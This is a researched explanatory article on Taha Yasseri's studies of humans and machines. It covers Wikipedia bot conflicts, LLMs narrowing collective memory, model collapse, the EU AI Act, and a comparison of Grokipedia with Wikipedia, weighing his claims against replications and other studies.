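# Taha Yasseri on large language models and their effects on society

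## Who Taha Yasseri is and why he studies humans and machines together

Taha Yasseri, born in Tehran in 1984, is a physicist turned sociologist who studies how people and computer programs behave when they work in the same online spaces. His early research examined quarrels among Wikipedia's volunteer editors and the automated programs that edit beside them. More recently, he has studied how large language models affect the way groups think, write and remember. He holds the Workday Chair of Technology and Society, a joint post at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin (TU Dublin), and directs the two universities' Centre for Sociology of Humans and Machines (SOHAM).

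A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on LLMs. Yasseri is interested in how LLMs affect collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems or judge questions better than its members could alone. The classic example is a crowd guessing a quantity. People err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel, and the average is often closer to the truth than any single guess. This works best when the guesses are independent or diverse. If everyone copies the same wrong number, averaging doesn't correct the error. Yasseri also writes about the knowledge commons, a body of information that volunteers build and anyone may use. The one he knows best is Wikipedia, which has more than 60 million articles in over 300 language editions.

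Workday, a company that sells software for managing staff and finances, funds his chair. In *Prof. Taha Yasseri Interview*, Katy Armstrong, a member of his school's alumni and development staff, asked how he and the company would benefit from each other. He said he has "academic freedom to design, conduct, and publicize my work independently" and gains industry insight and real-world data, while his findings should help Workday and other technology companies with "responsible AI integration". The assurance of independence is his own, and he did not set out the terms of the funding in his answer.

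### From physics to edit wars

Yasseri finished his doctorate at the University of Göttingen in 2010, on the tiny patterns that form on a surface under a beam of ions. This is a problem in complex systems, the study of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour can't be predicted from any single part. By 2012 he was in a department of theoretical physics in Budapest, applying the same approach to people. In *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) compared controversial articles with peaceful ones and found that conflict was associated with bursts of editing. Some disputes ended in consensus while others showed no prospect of it, and a few editors did most of the fighting. He went on to the Oxford Internet Institute, then to a chair of sociology at University College Dublin, and took up his present post in 2024.

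In *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, Yasseri (2024) explained that Facebook and X record friendships and likes, but that there is no equivalent network where people declare their enemies. Wikipedia comes close because its software logs every revert, an edit that restores an earlier version of an article and erases all later changes. He and his colleagues collected about 4.7 million reverts from the first ten years of 13 language editions.

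They also built a model of the editors. It extends a model that other researchers proposed in 2000, in which each editor holds an opinion between 0 and 1. When two editors meet and their opinions differ by less than a tolerance ε, both opinions move towards each other by the same amount. If the gap is larger, nothing changes. High tolerance brings everyone to 0.5, while low tolerance leaves separate camps that no longer influence each other. Yasseri and his co-authors added the article itself, which also has a value between 0 and 1. An editor whose opinion differs from the article by more than a second tolerance, ε_A, rewrites it towards their own view. If the difference is smaller, the editor leaves the article alone and their opinion moves towards it.

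In the simulations, camps that had stopped influencing each other directly began to do so through the shared text, and eventually everyone agreed. The consensus did not have to be the average of the starting opinions, let alone the truth. To reproduce Wikipedia's endless edit wars, the modellers had to let newcomers with random opinions replace old editors, then tune the replacement rate and the two tolerances until the output resembled the record. A model this adjustable can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that it is the one at work. Still, the idea that a shared text can steer people who no longer talk to one another may help explain why Yasseri later cared so much about who, or what, writes the text.

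### The bot study of 2017

Wikipedia's bots are scripts that volunteers write to do repetitive jobs such as fixing spelling, undoving vandalism and linking an article to its counterparts in other languages. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied how these bots interact with one another. Yasseri was the last of the four authors. The team took every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to roughly 2010. To find the bots, they searched for account names containing variants of the word "bot", added the accounts on Wikipedia's own list of active bots, and checked the results. Of 6,627 suspected bots, 1,549 were bots with an identifiable human owner.

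To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the complete text, for each version of each article. Two versions with the same fingerprint are identical, so someone must have undone everything in between. The team counted this as a revert by the editor who restored the old version against the editor who had first changed it. For each pair of editors they then measured three things:

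- **Latency:** the average time between successive reverts, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Imbalance:** |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of times each has reverted the other.
- **Reciprocity:** the number of times the reverting side changed, divided by the most it could have changed, a + b − 1.

If two bots take turns reverting each other, three times each, imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 1. If one bot reverts the other six times and the other never reverts back, imbalance is 1 and reciprocity is 0.

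Over the ten years, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human reverted other humans 3 times. But bots make far more edits than people, and reverts made up a smaller share of their edits, so Yasseri and his co-authors did not conclude that bots fight more. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, while those between two humans typically came two minutes, a day or a year apart. Bots also reverted each other back and forth, whereas reverts between humans tended to be one-sided. Bots that maintained links between language editions accounted for most of the conflict. Yasseri and his co-authors thought the editions' slightly different naming rules were a likely cause, since the bots' owners had no formal way of coordinating.

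From this the four authors inferred that even a system of simple, well-meant programs can have complex and unintended effects. In his own essay, *Never mind killer robots*, Yasseri (2017) went further. He wrote that a system becomes less predictable as it grows and as each bot gains autonomy, and that the unpredictability rises "exponentially" with the number of bots. The study did not measure this. If anything, one of its results suggests the opposite, because exchanges between bots were more balanced in the smaller editions, which the four took as a hint that conflict is more likely where there are fewer bots. Yasseri also contrasted efficient German bots with quarrelsome Portuguese ones and wrote that only differences between their human owners could explain the gap. In the study, that gap (24 reverts per bot against 185) disappears after adjusting for the Portuguese bots' greater activity.

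Geiger and Halfaker (2017), two researchers with long experience of Wikipedia, raised a more serious challenge the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the analysis on seven language editions up to 2016 and read samples of the 924,945 bot-bot reverts they found. Their opening example is Addbot, which reverted other bots 146,614 times in under three weeks of March 2013 while removing old inter-language links that Wikipedia had moved to a central database called Wikidata. Wikipedia's community had approved this work after a public application. Under the original study's definition, it would still be the greatest bot war on record.

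Most other cases were of this sort. On English Wikipedia, link maintenance and redirect repair accounted for about 94% of bot-bot reverts in articles, and 93% of the reverts were the only one between those two bots on that page. Geiger and Halfaker put genuine conflict at about 0.5% of bot-bot reverts in articles, and at no more than 4% on their most cautious count. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the reverts were counted. The 2017 team followed each pair of bots across all articles, so two link-fixing bots could accumulate many reverts without reverting each other more than once on any page.

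The replication also undercuts a claim in Yasseri's essay that pairs of bots undid each other's work for years without anyone noticing. In every real conflict Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found and settled the problem. Yasseri and his co-authors accepted much of this in a 2024 review, writing that such encounters rarely indicate a direct conflict of opinion and are mostly routine maintenance, or else reflect disputes between the bots' owners.

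The study is a weak guide to LLMs. Its bots mostly followed fixed rules, ran from labelled accounts and needed approval before they could edit. They did not hold conversations or compose arguments, and nobody measured what readers came to believe. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that they had covered a very small part of all internet bots, and that the conflict they saw had probably ended in 2013 with the move to Wikidata. The question of what happens when many programs, each doing what its owner wants, work on the same material still applies to LLMs.

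### The mixed group as the thing to study

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) turn that question into a research programme in their review, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *A new sociology of humans and machines*. In the freely available version, *Human-machine social systems*, they argue that people and machines now form a single social system, and that researchers who look at only one side will predict its behaviour badly. They define a machine as part of the system if its behaviour both influences other actors and responds to them.

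The argument starts with a few bots joining a group of people without anyone knowing. The outcome changes simply because bots act differently from people. If the people find out, they treat the bots differently from how they treat each other, usually cooperating less with them. The bots also react to other bots, and the mere suspicion that machines are present can change how people treat each other. Testing one person with one program can reveal the drop in cooperation, but not the last two effects.

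Two of the review's cases show how much results depend on the mix of humans and machines. In one experiment, bots that made small random moves from central positions in a network helped human groups coordinate faster, even when the participants knew they were dealing with machines. In financial markets, trading algorithms generally make prices more accurate, but they resemble one another and react similarly to the same news. In the "flash crash" of 2010, they amplified the price swings. The authors conclude that regulators should protect diversity among machines as well as check how well each one works.

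This is a narrative review of selected examples, as its authors say. They also leave out recommender systems and what they call "cyborgs", which include humans assisted by bots. A person who drafts an encyclopedia entry with ChatGPT arguably belongs in that group, so the 2024 framework did not clearly cover one of the most common uses of an LLM.

### Danger, fear and over-excitement

Yasseri sees explaining AI to the public as part of his job. He told Armstrong there is "a lot of myth, fear, and over-excitement" about new technologies, and AI in particular. His statements about large-scale danger follow from his work on complex systems. His 2017 essay responded to an open letter in which the heads of more than 100 AI companies warned the United Nations about autonomous weapons. "The real threat is much bigger," Yasseri wrote, referring to the unpredictable behaviour of many machines together.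 He imagined driverless cars from different countries meeting at a junction, and then a system of killer robots. He gave no probabilities and did not discuss human extinction or a machine that pursues its own goals.

In their joint review of 2024, Tsvetkova and colleagues make a related argument. They note the renewed fear of an uncontrollable general AI and reply that simple programs can also do damage when they are numerous and depend on one another. They advise policymakers to see AI as many different machines and algorithms rather than "a single existential threat". This advice is well supported for flash crashes and misinformation. It does not answer people who fear one very capable system, because the review's evidence comes almost entirely from simple ones. The world could face both problems.

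### His position in 2026

His most recent statement of the programme is a chapter to which he and two co-authors contributed equally. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) ask how familiar social mechanisms change when one of the parties is a machine. One example is reciprocity. In a repeated game where each player could cooperate with or exploit the other, bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but the advantage vanished once players learned they were facing a bot. People responded to what their partner did, but felt less obliged to return a machine's favours.

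The authors also consider authority, imagining software that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question its suggestions and a manager decides. In another, the suggestions become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure from them. The software is the same in both offices, but the second office's rules give it far more influence.

When Yasseri took up the chair, he told Armstrong that people now interact daily with artefacts whose agency, creativity and language are "comparable to our own". In 2026 he and his colleagues took a more careful tone than in some of his earlier remarks. They wrote that fluent conversation does not establish human-like understanding, and asked researchers to distinguish what a system does from what people believe it is doing. They also distinguished a habit that outlasts an encounter with a machine from a lasting social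 norm. In one experiment, pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely. Steering assistance made them less likely to give way to each other in turn, and the effect persisted after the experimenters switched the assistance off. This is evidence that the effect can carry over between two people, but a norm would also need shared expectations and reinforcement across many encounters, which take longer studies to detect.

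The chapter still cites the Wikipedia bots as an example of "persistent conflicts" between software agents, without the qualification that Yasseri and his co-authors had accepted two years earlier. The authors acknowledge Workday's support and disclose that they used ChatGPT to draft and revise selected passages. The chapter also covers AI in recruitment and performance evaluation, which are close to Workday's business.

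The chapter describes experiments by other researchers in which populations made up entirely of LLM agents formed shared conventions that a committed minority could overturn. These agents are much closer to the systems that now concern Yasseri than the link-fixing scripts of 2010 were. Yasseri and colleagues treat the findings as a source of hypotheses, and say that only direct study can establish whether the same happens in groups of both people and machines.

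## How LLMs could narrow what a society knows and remembers

In Yasseri's model of Wikipedia, a shared article could draw together editors who no longer influenced each other directly. *The Memory Machine* (2025), his essay for Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, is about collective memory, the account of the past that a society shares and passes on. He worries that when LLMs write much of what people read about the past, this memory could become homogenised, losing variety in views or wording because many people draw on the same source.

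Yasseri argues that LLMs usually give the dominant account of an event and leave out rarer ones, because they tend to produce the likeliest wording and some accounts appear far more often than others in their training text. He says readers treat these answers as authoritative because they are fluent and well organised. Readers may then fall for an illusion of consensus, the false belief that a question is settled, which arises when people hear one source's claim repeatedly or hear it stated with authority. People who disagree then think few others do and keep quiet, which makes their opinion seem rarer still. Yasseri takes this step from the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who called it the spiral of silence. Meanwhile, LLMs' answers spread across the web, where developers collect text to train new models, and the process repeats with less varied text.

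Yasseri contrasts LLMs with Wikipedia, where rival accounts can coexist and anyone can see how editors arrived at the text. The essay reports no new data. The steps in its argument depend on quite different kinds of research, and some are much better supported than others.

### An illustration with 100 texts

Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 texts discuss a disputed event, with 70 taking view A and 30 taking view B. A model that always gives the most likely view will answer A every time, while one that samples in proportion to its training text will preserve the split, answering A about 70 times in 100 and B about 30 times.

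If the output of the model that always answers A replaces a random half of the texts, 50 old texts remain, of which 35 take view A and 15 take view B. The 50 new texts all take view A, so the split becomes 85 to 15. Another round makes it 92.5 to 7.5, and after n rounds B's share is 30 × (1/2)ⁿ per cent.

A common measure of diversity is the effective number of views, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of view i. It equals 2 when two views are equally common and 1 when only one is left. Here it falls from 1.84 to 1.53 and then to 1.31.

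The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model never gives the less likely view, and nobody asks it for one.
- Its output replaces older texts instead of joining them.
- People write nothing new.
- The next developer trains on everything, without filtering out what a model wrote.

Relaxing these assumptions changes the outcome a good deal. If each round adds 50 texts for A and deletes nothing, B's share falls to 20% and then 15%, but all 30 of its texts remain available. If people write half of each new corpus afresh, still divided 70 to 30, B's share drops to 15% and stays there. Even sampling in proportion preserves the split only on average. In a small corpus, chance can eliminate a rare view, and a model that learns only from that corpus can't recover it.

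### How varied the answers are

Chatbots normally sample their words, so how close they come to always giving the same answer has to be measured. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times to more than 70 language models. They measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. If these findings are right, switching to another chatbot may not give a reader much variety.

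However, two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look alike on this measure even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests.

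Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest contained dozens of other comparisons, many of them in answers that listed several metaphors. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. This suggests that LLMs can often produce rarer answers when users ask for them, though most users probably don't ask.

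Wright, Masud and colleagues' *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) is closer to Yasseri's concern than research on metaphors, since most of its 155 topics are historical events or public figures from 12 countries. They used 200 request templates on 27 LLMs, broke the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning and measured diversity as the effective number of claims on each topic. Diversity generally rose between late 2022 and 2025, except in the Qwen family of models, which is evidence against steady narrowing. But even the most varied system, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with at least 3,110 for the top pages of a Google search, and larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones.

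The same study is the best support for Yasseri's point about marginal accounts. For topics from five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English Wikipedia article significantly more than the one in the local language, and the reverse was not true for any country. However, the researchers asked their questions in English, so we can't tell from this what someone asking in Russian or Portuguese would read.

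Many chatbots now search the web and pass what they find to the model, which can then use current information and compare a claim with sources. Yasseri's statement in the essay that LLMs cannot verify facts or reach real-time information is therefore true only of a model that works from its training alone. In Wright and colleagues' tests, this use of search, called retrieval-augmented generation, added about 657 to an average diversity score of 940. It helped more with topics from the United States than with those from many other countries, probably because the team searched from the US.

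Chatbots that search the web can still repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots with false claims, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Perplexity, which relies on web search, debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later.

### What people write with LLMs

Human writing could also become more homogeneous when people use LLMs to draft and edit. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reviews research on this effect, including an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from an LLM improved the ratings of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. Writers have little reason to notice this similarity or stop using LLMs, because each of them benefits and the similarity is visible only when many stories are compared.

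People can use similar wording and still hold different views. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which LLMs made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content unchanged. It also cites a controlled study by Padmakumar and He, who found less diversity across authors' argumentative essays when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. A uniform style would matter much less for collective memory than a uniform account of events, such as who started a war.

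One result goes against Yasseri. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) examined news articles that LLMs had produced by imitating existing ones. On average, these were less similar to human-written articles, so adding them increased the variety of meaning. Their similarity also varied less, and they left out information about sources. A reader could easily mistake several such rewrites for independent reports.

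### From a fluent answer to silence

There is some evidence that these answers influence readers. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reported a study in which reading AI-written history summaries shifted people's social and political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. This shift does not establish that readers give the answers the authority Yasseri expects, because people can change their minds without concluding that everyone else agrees.

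In four experiments on the illusion of consensus, people were as confident in a conclusion that came from one primary source as in one that came from several independent sources. They were equally confident even immediately after saying that independent sources were more believable. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people take frequent citation as a sign that a source is good.

These experiments did not test chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot one question sees only one answer. For repetition to have an effect, the same claim has to reach people by several routes, perhaps through a chatbot, a news article and a colleague's report, without their realising that all three came from one model. This is plausible where LLMs write much of what people read, but the essay does not state this extra condition explicitly.

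There is good evidence that people who feel outnumbered speak less. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed members of political communities on Reddit and found them less likely to share a view when they thought they were in the minority, despite the site's relative anonymity. They were more willing to share when they saw the community as diverse. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern among LLMs talking to each other. They noted that the usual psychological explanation, fear of isolation, does not directly apply to LLMs, so their experiment can't replace one on people.

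None of these studies follows people through the whole sequence, in which a chatbot's answer changes what they think others believe, and that affects whether they speak or stay silent. This is the weakest part of Yasseri's causal argument. Research on LLMs and society has a similar gap more broadly. In *The Emergence of Social Science of Large Language Models*, Jia and Zhao (2025) reviewed 270 studies and found a lack of research explaining the mechanisms behind what they described.

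### When output becomes training data

The last link has become more realistic since the essay appeared. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million webpages and corrected for the detection software's errors. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that an LLM had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025.

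This share is well below the half in the illustration. If 24 of the 100 texts came from a model that always answered A, and people wrote the other 76 in the old proportion, the split would be about 77 to 23. This probably overstates the effect, because the 24% includes pages where an LLM only edited someone's own words. AI text is also more common on sites with few links to them (27.5% of pages) than on the most central ones (11.6%), including Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text.

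Computer scientists worry about a related problem called model collapse, in which models degrade as they train on the output of earlier models, often losing rare patterns first. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on such output, and typically appears within a few generations when the training data includes too little fresh human data. As in the illustration, it matters whether new text replaces the old or is added to it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the results can differ sharply, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a dispute over whether keeping the old text prevents collapse or only delays it.

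Some researchers think the threat of model collapse is exaggerated. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of collapse, some of them in conflict, and argues that popular accounts oversimplify a complicated finding. The choice of definition matters a lot for Yasseri's purposes because much of this research measures a model's errors. A model could make few errors and still present only one side of a historical dispute, so evidence that developers can avoid collapse would not settle his concern.

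### The broader case from 2024

Yasseri had already helped to make a more balanced argument in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (2024), a perspective article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Jason Burton and 27 co-authors. Its argument is based on existing research, not an experiment.

According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, translation and writing assistance from LLMs let people from different backgrounds join a discussion on more equal terms. LLMs can also speed up the search for ideas, supply information, summarise opinions and help a group find agreement. The summary's risks include false consensus, which Yasseri later took up in his essay, and a threat to the knowledge commons, because people who get answers from a company's chatbot may stop contributing to Wikipedia or to Stack Overflow,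 where programmers answer each other's questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* also lists the spread of false information as a risk.

The access argument is directly relevant to collective memory, but *The Memory Machine* hardly mentions it. Someone who writes poor English could use an LLM to share a local account of an event with a much larger audience. It is an open empirical question whether this widens the record more than LLMs' default answers narrow it.

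Burton and his co-authors recommend that developers disclose the sources of their training data and submit to external audits and monitoring. According to the Lamarr Institute's *How Large Language Models Affect Social Collaboration*, they also propose diversity in development and training.

### His remedies and the EU AI Act

In the essay, Yasseri asks for training data that includes marginalised groups' perspectives, with documented and audited sources. He suggests that the law require regular bias assessments, transparency reports and a way for individuals to contest and correct wrong outputs. He writes that current rules such as the EU AI Act do not meet these requirements. He also wants public education in how LLMs work, and research into models that preserve diversity.

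He was at best half right about transparency. Article 53 of the Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the LLMs behind chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The Act already included this duty when he wrote, though it applied only from August 2025. Providers must also document training, testing and evaluation results under Article 53(1)(a), but they give this file to the authorities on request and not to the public. Under Annex XI, the file should cover where the data came from, how the provider selected it and, where applicable, methods for detecting identifiable biases. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from keeping this file.

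The Act partly addresses bias. Article 53 requires providers to describe their methods for finding bias, but not to run regular assessments and publish the results, or to use diverse data. Providers of the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risks, must also assess and reduce those risks, according to the European Commission's explanatory notice on the training summary. It is unclear whether a slow loss of historical perspectives would count as such a risk.

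Yasseri's point about contesting errors still holds, because the EU's AI Act gives readers no general right to have a chatbot's answer corrected. Gao Ya (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that any person or organisation can now complain to the EU's AI Office about a suspected breach of the Act. But a chatbot can give a one-sided account of a war without its provider breaking any rule.

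Enforcement has become stronger since the essay. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026) in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Gao also described a new duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Yasseri did not ask for this, but it could help developers exclude model output from later training data if the marks survive copying and editing.

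The more diverse training data Yasseri recommends may not be enough. In the illustration, raising view B from 30 texts to 45 changes nothing if the model always gives the most likely view. Regular tests of the model's answers would catch this, so his bias assessments look more useful than data rules alone. Digital literacy, another of his remedies, could help by teaching people to ask for competing accounts and check where a claim came from. General warnings may help less, because people in the consensus experiments knew that independent sources were better, but this made no difference to their confidence.

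## What LLMs do to Wikipedia, and what Grokipedia does differently

Volunteers can use chatbots to write or edit Wikipedia articles, so the problems Yasseri describes in *The Memory Machine* can affect Wikipedia too. In *Wikipedia at the Crossroads*, from May 2025, he expected LLMs to help with drafting, proofreading and translation, and to make editing easier for newcomers by offering suggestions. The risks he listed include errors and standard narratives, as in the earlier essay, and volunteers losing interest if a machine takes over their work.

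Yasseri wants LLMs to take on repetitive tasks while people keep the decisions that need context and judgement. Many of Wikipedia's language editions already monitor edits by bots and new users, and he suggests extending this to LLM-assisted edits. Otherwise, he warns, a page could create an illusion of consensus. He repeats his call for public education, since a typical editor may not know that an LLM's output is "made up".

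The English edition has since adopted stricter rules. In August 2025 its editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if an LLM had plainly written it and nobody had reviewed the result. In March 2026 they prohibited using LLMs to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing, and to translate an article from another language edition if they check the translation. The rule therefore keeps two of the benefits Yasseri lists but gives up drafting. His proposal would allow more LLM text, under supervision. Both approaches share a practical weakness because they depend on editors admitting that they used an LLM or on someone else noticing.

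### Are readers and volunteers leaving?

Some evidence bears on his worry about disengagement, though most of it concerns readers. Researchers at King's College London found no fall in Wikipedia's total page views after ChatGPT appeared, but views grew more slowly where ChatGPT was available. A team led from MIT found that views fell further for articles that resembled ChatGPT's output, as one would expect if people were asking the chatbot instead. The team's evidence on editing was weaker. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported a drop of about 8% in human page views. That figure has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of chatbots from other changes in how people look things up.

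If Wikipedia loses readers, it could also lose editors, because most people read it before they think of editing it. So far, though, there is little evidence that volunteers are leaving because of LLMs.

### His argument before Grokipedia's launch

Grokipedia goes much further than adding an LLM to Wikipedia, because the LLM Grok writes its articles. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Musk had complained that Wikipedia was politically biased and promised a more accurate encyclopedia.

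In *Grokipedia*, an article written for the website The Conversation shortly before the launch, Yasseri (2025) agreed with Musk that Wikipedia is biased. Its editors may cite only published sources, so they import the biases of the media and academia. As volunteers, they also tend to have similar motives and often similar politics, and 80% to 90% of those on the English edition identify as male. As evidence of political bias, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, cite earlier research that found Wikipedia has a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment.

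Yasseri defended Wikipedia on the grounds that anyone can see its bias and do something about it. Edit histories and talk pages record the disputes, and warnings mark contested claims. Grok was trained on much the same material, including Wikipedia, so he expected it to inherit the same biases but hide them behind confident prose. He cited a study that put 2,500 political questions to each of four LLMs. Grok was the closest to neutral, but still left of centre. He also noted that xAI is a commercial venture, which may give it a reason to favour whatever attracts attention and revenue.

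Yasseri's argument is weakest where it moves from "visible" to "correctable". Editors who share an outlook can settle a dispute in public and still get it wrong, as in his own model, where editors reached a consensus that need not be true. He seems to recognise this, since he ends by asking Wikipedia's critics to recruit editors from more varied backgrounds. Still, an outsider who thinks a sentence in a Wikipedia article is unfair can at least find out who wrote it and what others said against it.

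### Comparing 17,790 pairs of articles

Three days after Grokipedia launched, Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi, a doctoral student at his centre, posted a preprint comparing 382 pairs of articles. Later versions of the preprint, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), start from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia, of which 17,790 had a counterpart on Grokipedia. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study in May 2026 as *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, with Mohammadi as lead author.

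Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words, 22% more than Wikipedia's 6,280. (In their discussion, the two authors call Grokipedia's articles "several times longer", which these averages don't support.) Grokipedia had 20.8 references per 1,000 words, and Wikipedia had 35.0. At these averages, an article would have about 159 references on Grokipedia and 220 on Wikipedia, so Grok seems to have cut references as well as spreading them over more text.

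To find out how much of the text was the same, Yasseri and Mohammadi used eight measures of similarity:

| Measure | What it compares | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Distinct words in both articles, divided by distinct words in either | 0.43 |
| TF–IDF similarity | Word frequencies, with extra weight for words that are rare in other articles | 0.68 |
| Overlap (three measures) | Single words, two-word and three-word sequences in common | 0.64, 0.41, 0.37 |
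| Semantic similarity | Overall meaning, using embeddings | 0.86 |
| BERTScore | Words, matched by their meaning in context | 0.31 |
| Stylistic similarity | Features of the writing style | 0.88 |

The semantic score of 0.86 is high partly because the articles in each pair share a topic, which also raised the scores for the chatbots' answers. Shared three-word sequences are better evidence of copying, but their average is misleading. If 34% of pairs shared every such sequence and the other 66% shared only 5% of them, the average would be 0.37, the figure in the study, although no pair would be close to it.

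The eight measures are on different scales (0.80 is below average for meaning but far above average for three-word sequences), so the researchers merged them into one combined score. The scores had two peaks, one for near-copies and one for articles that differed substantially. Pairs with a negative combined score were classed as low-similarity. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), which announced the PNAS paper, Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of the articles.

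This partly supports Yasseri's forecast, since about a third of the sample reproduced Wikipedia closely and presumably inherited its faults. His forecast covered the rewritten majority less fully.

### The source-bias shift

For the political comparison, Yasseri and Mohammadi looked at the news outlets each article cites. A public dataset gives each outlet a score, negative for left-leaning and positive for right-leaning. The source-bias shift is the average score of the outlets in the Grokipedia article minus the average for the matching Wikipedia article.

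In an invented example, a Wikipedia article cites four outlets at −0.5 and one at 0, an average of −0.4. The matching Grokipedia article cites three at −0.5 and one at +0.5, an average of −0.25. The shift is −0.25 − (−0.4) = +0.15. Grokipedia's sources are, on average, to the right of Wikipedia's but still left of centre.

The same +0.15 shift can occur without any right-leaning sources. If Grokipedia cited just two outlets, one at −0.5 and one at 0, its average would also be −0.25. A positive shift may therefore mean that Grok added conservative outlets, or only that it dropped some liberal ones.

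In the study, close copies had a shift near zero, which would follow if Grok copied the references along with the text. The rewritten articles varied more and tended to shift right, but their sources remained predominantly left-leaning.

Accounts of where the shift occurred differ. The preprint's abstract and the university's announcement of the PNAS paper both list history and religion, and literature and art. In the preprint's results, the strongest shifts are in religion, history, languages and business. Politics is not among those four, though it is among the subjects with the lowest similarity. Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds* includes politics in its account of the published paper. Religion and history appear in every version, so they are the safest to cite.

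### Did xAI intend it?

In the preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi suggest that the shift might reflect "a systematic decision by the creators". They add that nobody can check this, because xAI has not published Grok's instructions and settings. According to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), Musk said programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". That instruction explains why Grok rewrote the articles, but not why they shifted in the direction they did.

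The shift to the right could also be unintentional. Wikipedia's news sources lean left on average, so if Grok searched the web and added outlets from a wider pool whose average was nearer the centre, the mean would move right. This wouldn't easily explain why some subjects moved more than others. Deliberate slanting doesn't easily explain that pattern either, at least on the preprint's figures, because one would expect to see it first in politics. The suggestion about the creators is unproven, and settling it would require access to Grok's instructions or experiments with Grok under different ones.

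The measure has other limits. An outlet's rating doesn't describe the article that cites it, and a writer can cite a conservative newspaper for a football score or a liberal one to support a conservative argument. The left–right scale is American, so it poorly suits subjects such as Indian religious history. The sample favours famous and contentious subjects, because those attract the most edits. The researchers also didn't test accuracy, although Musk had promised in a post that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy" (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*).

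### What other researchers found

The closest independent check is *What did Elon change?* by Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) of Cornell Tech, which compared Grokipedia with a full copy of English Wikipedia. It too found that Grokipedia's articles were longer and derived much of their content from Wikipedia. Its analysis of sources was different, measuring how often each site cites outlets that Wikipedia's editors deem "generally unreliable" or have blacklisted. Grokipedia has many more of these citations. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta reported some of the study's early counts, including 34 citations of the conspiracy site InfoWars, which Wikipedia never cites, and 42 of the white nationalist forum Stormfront.

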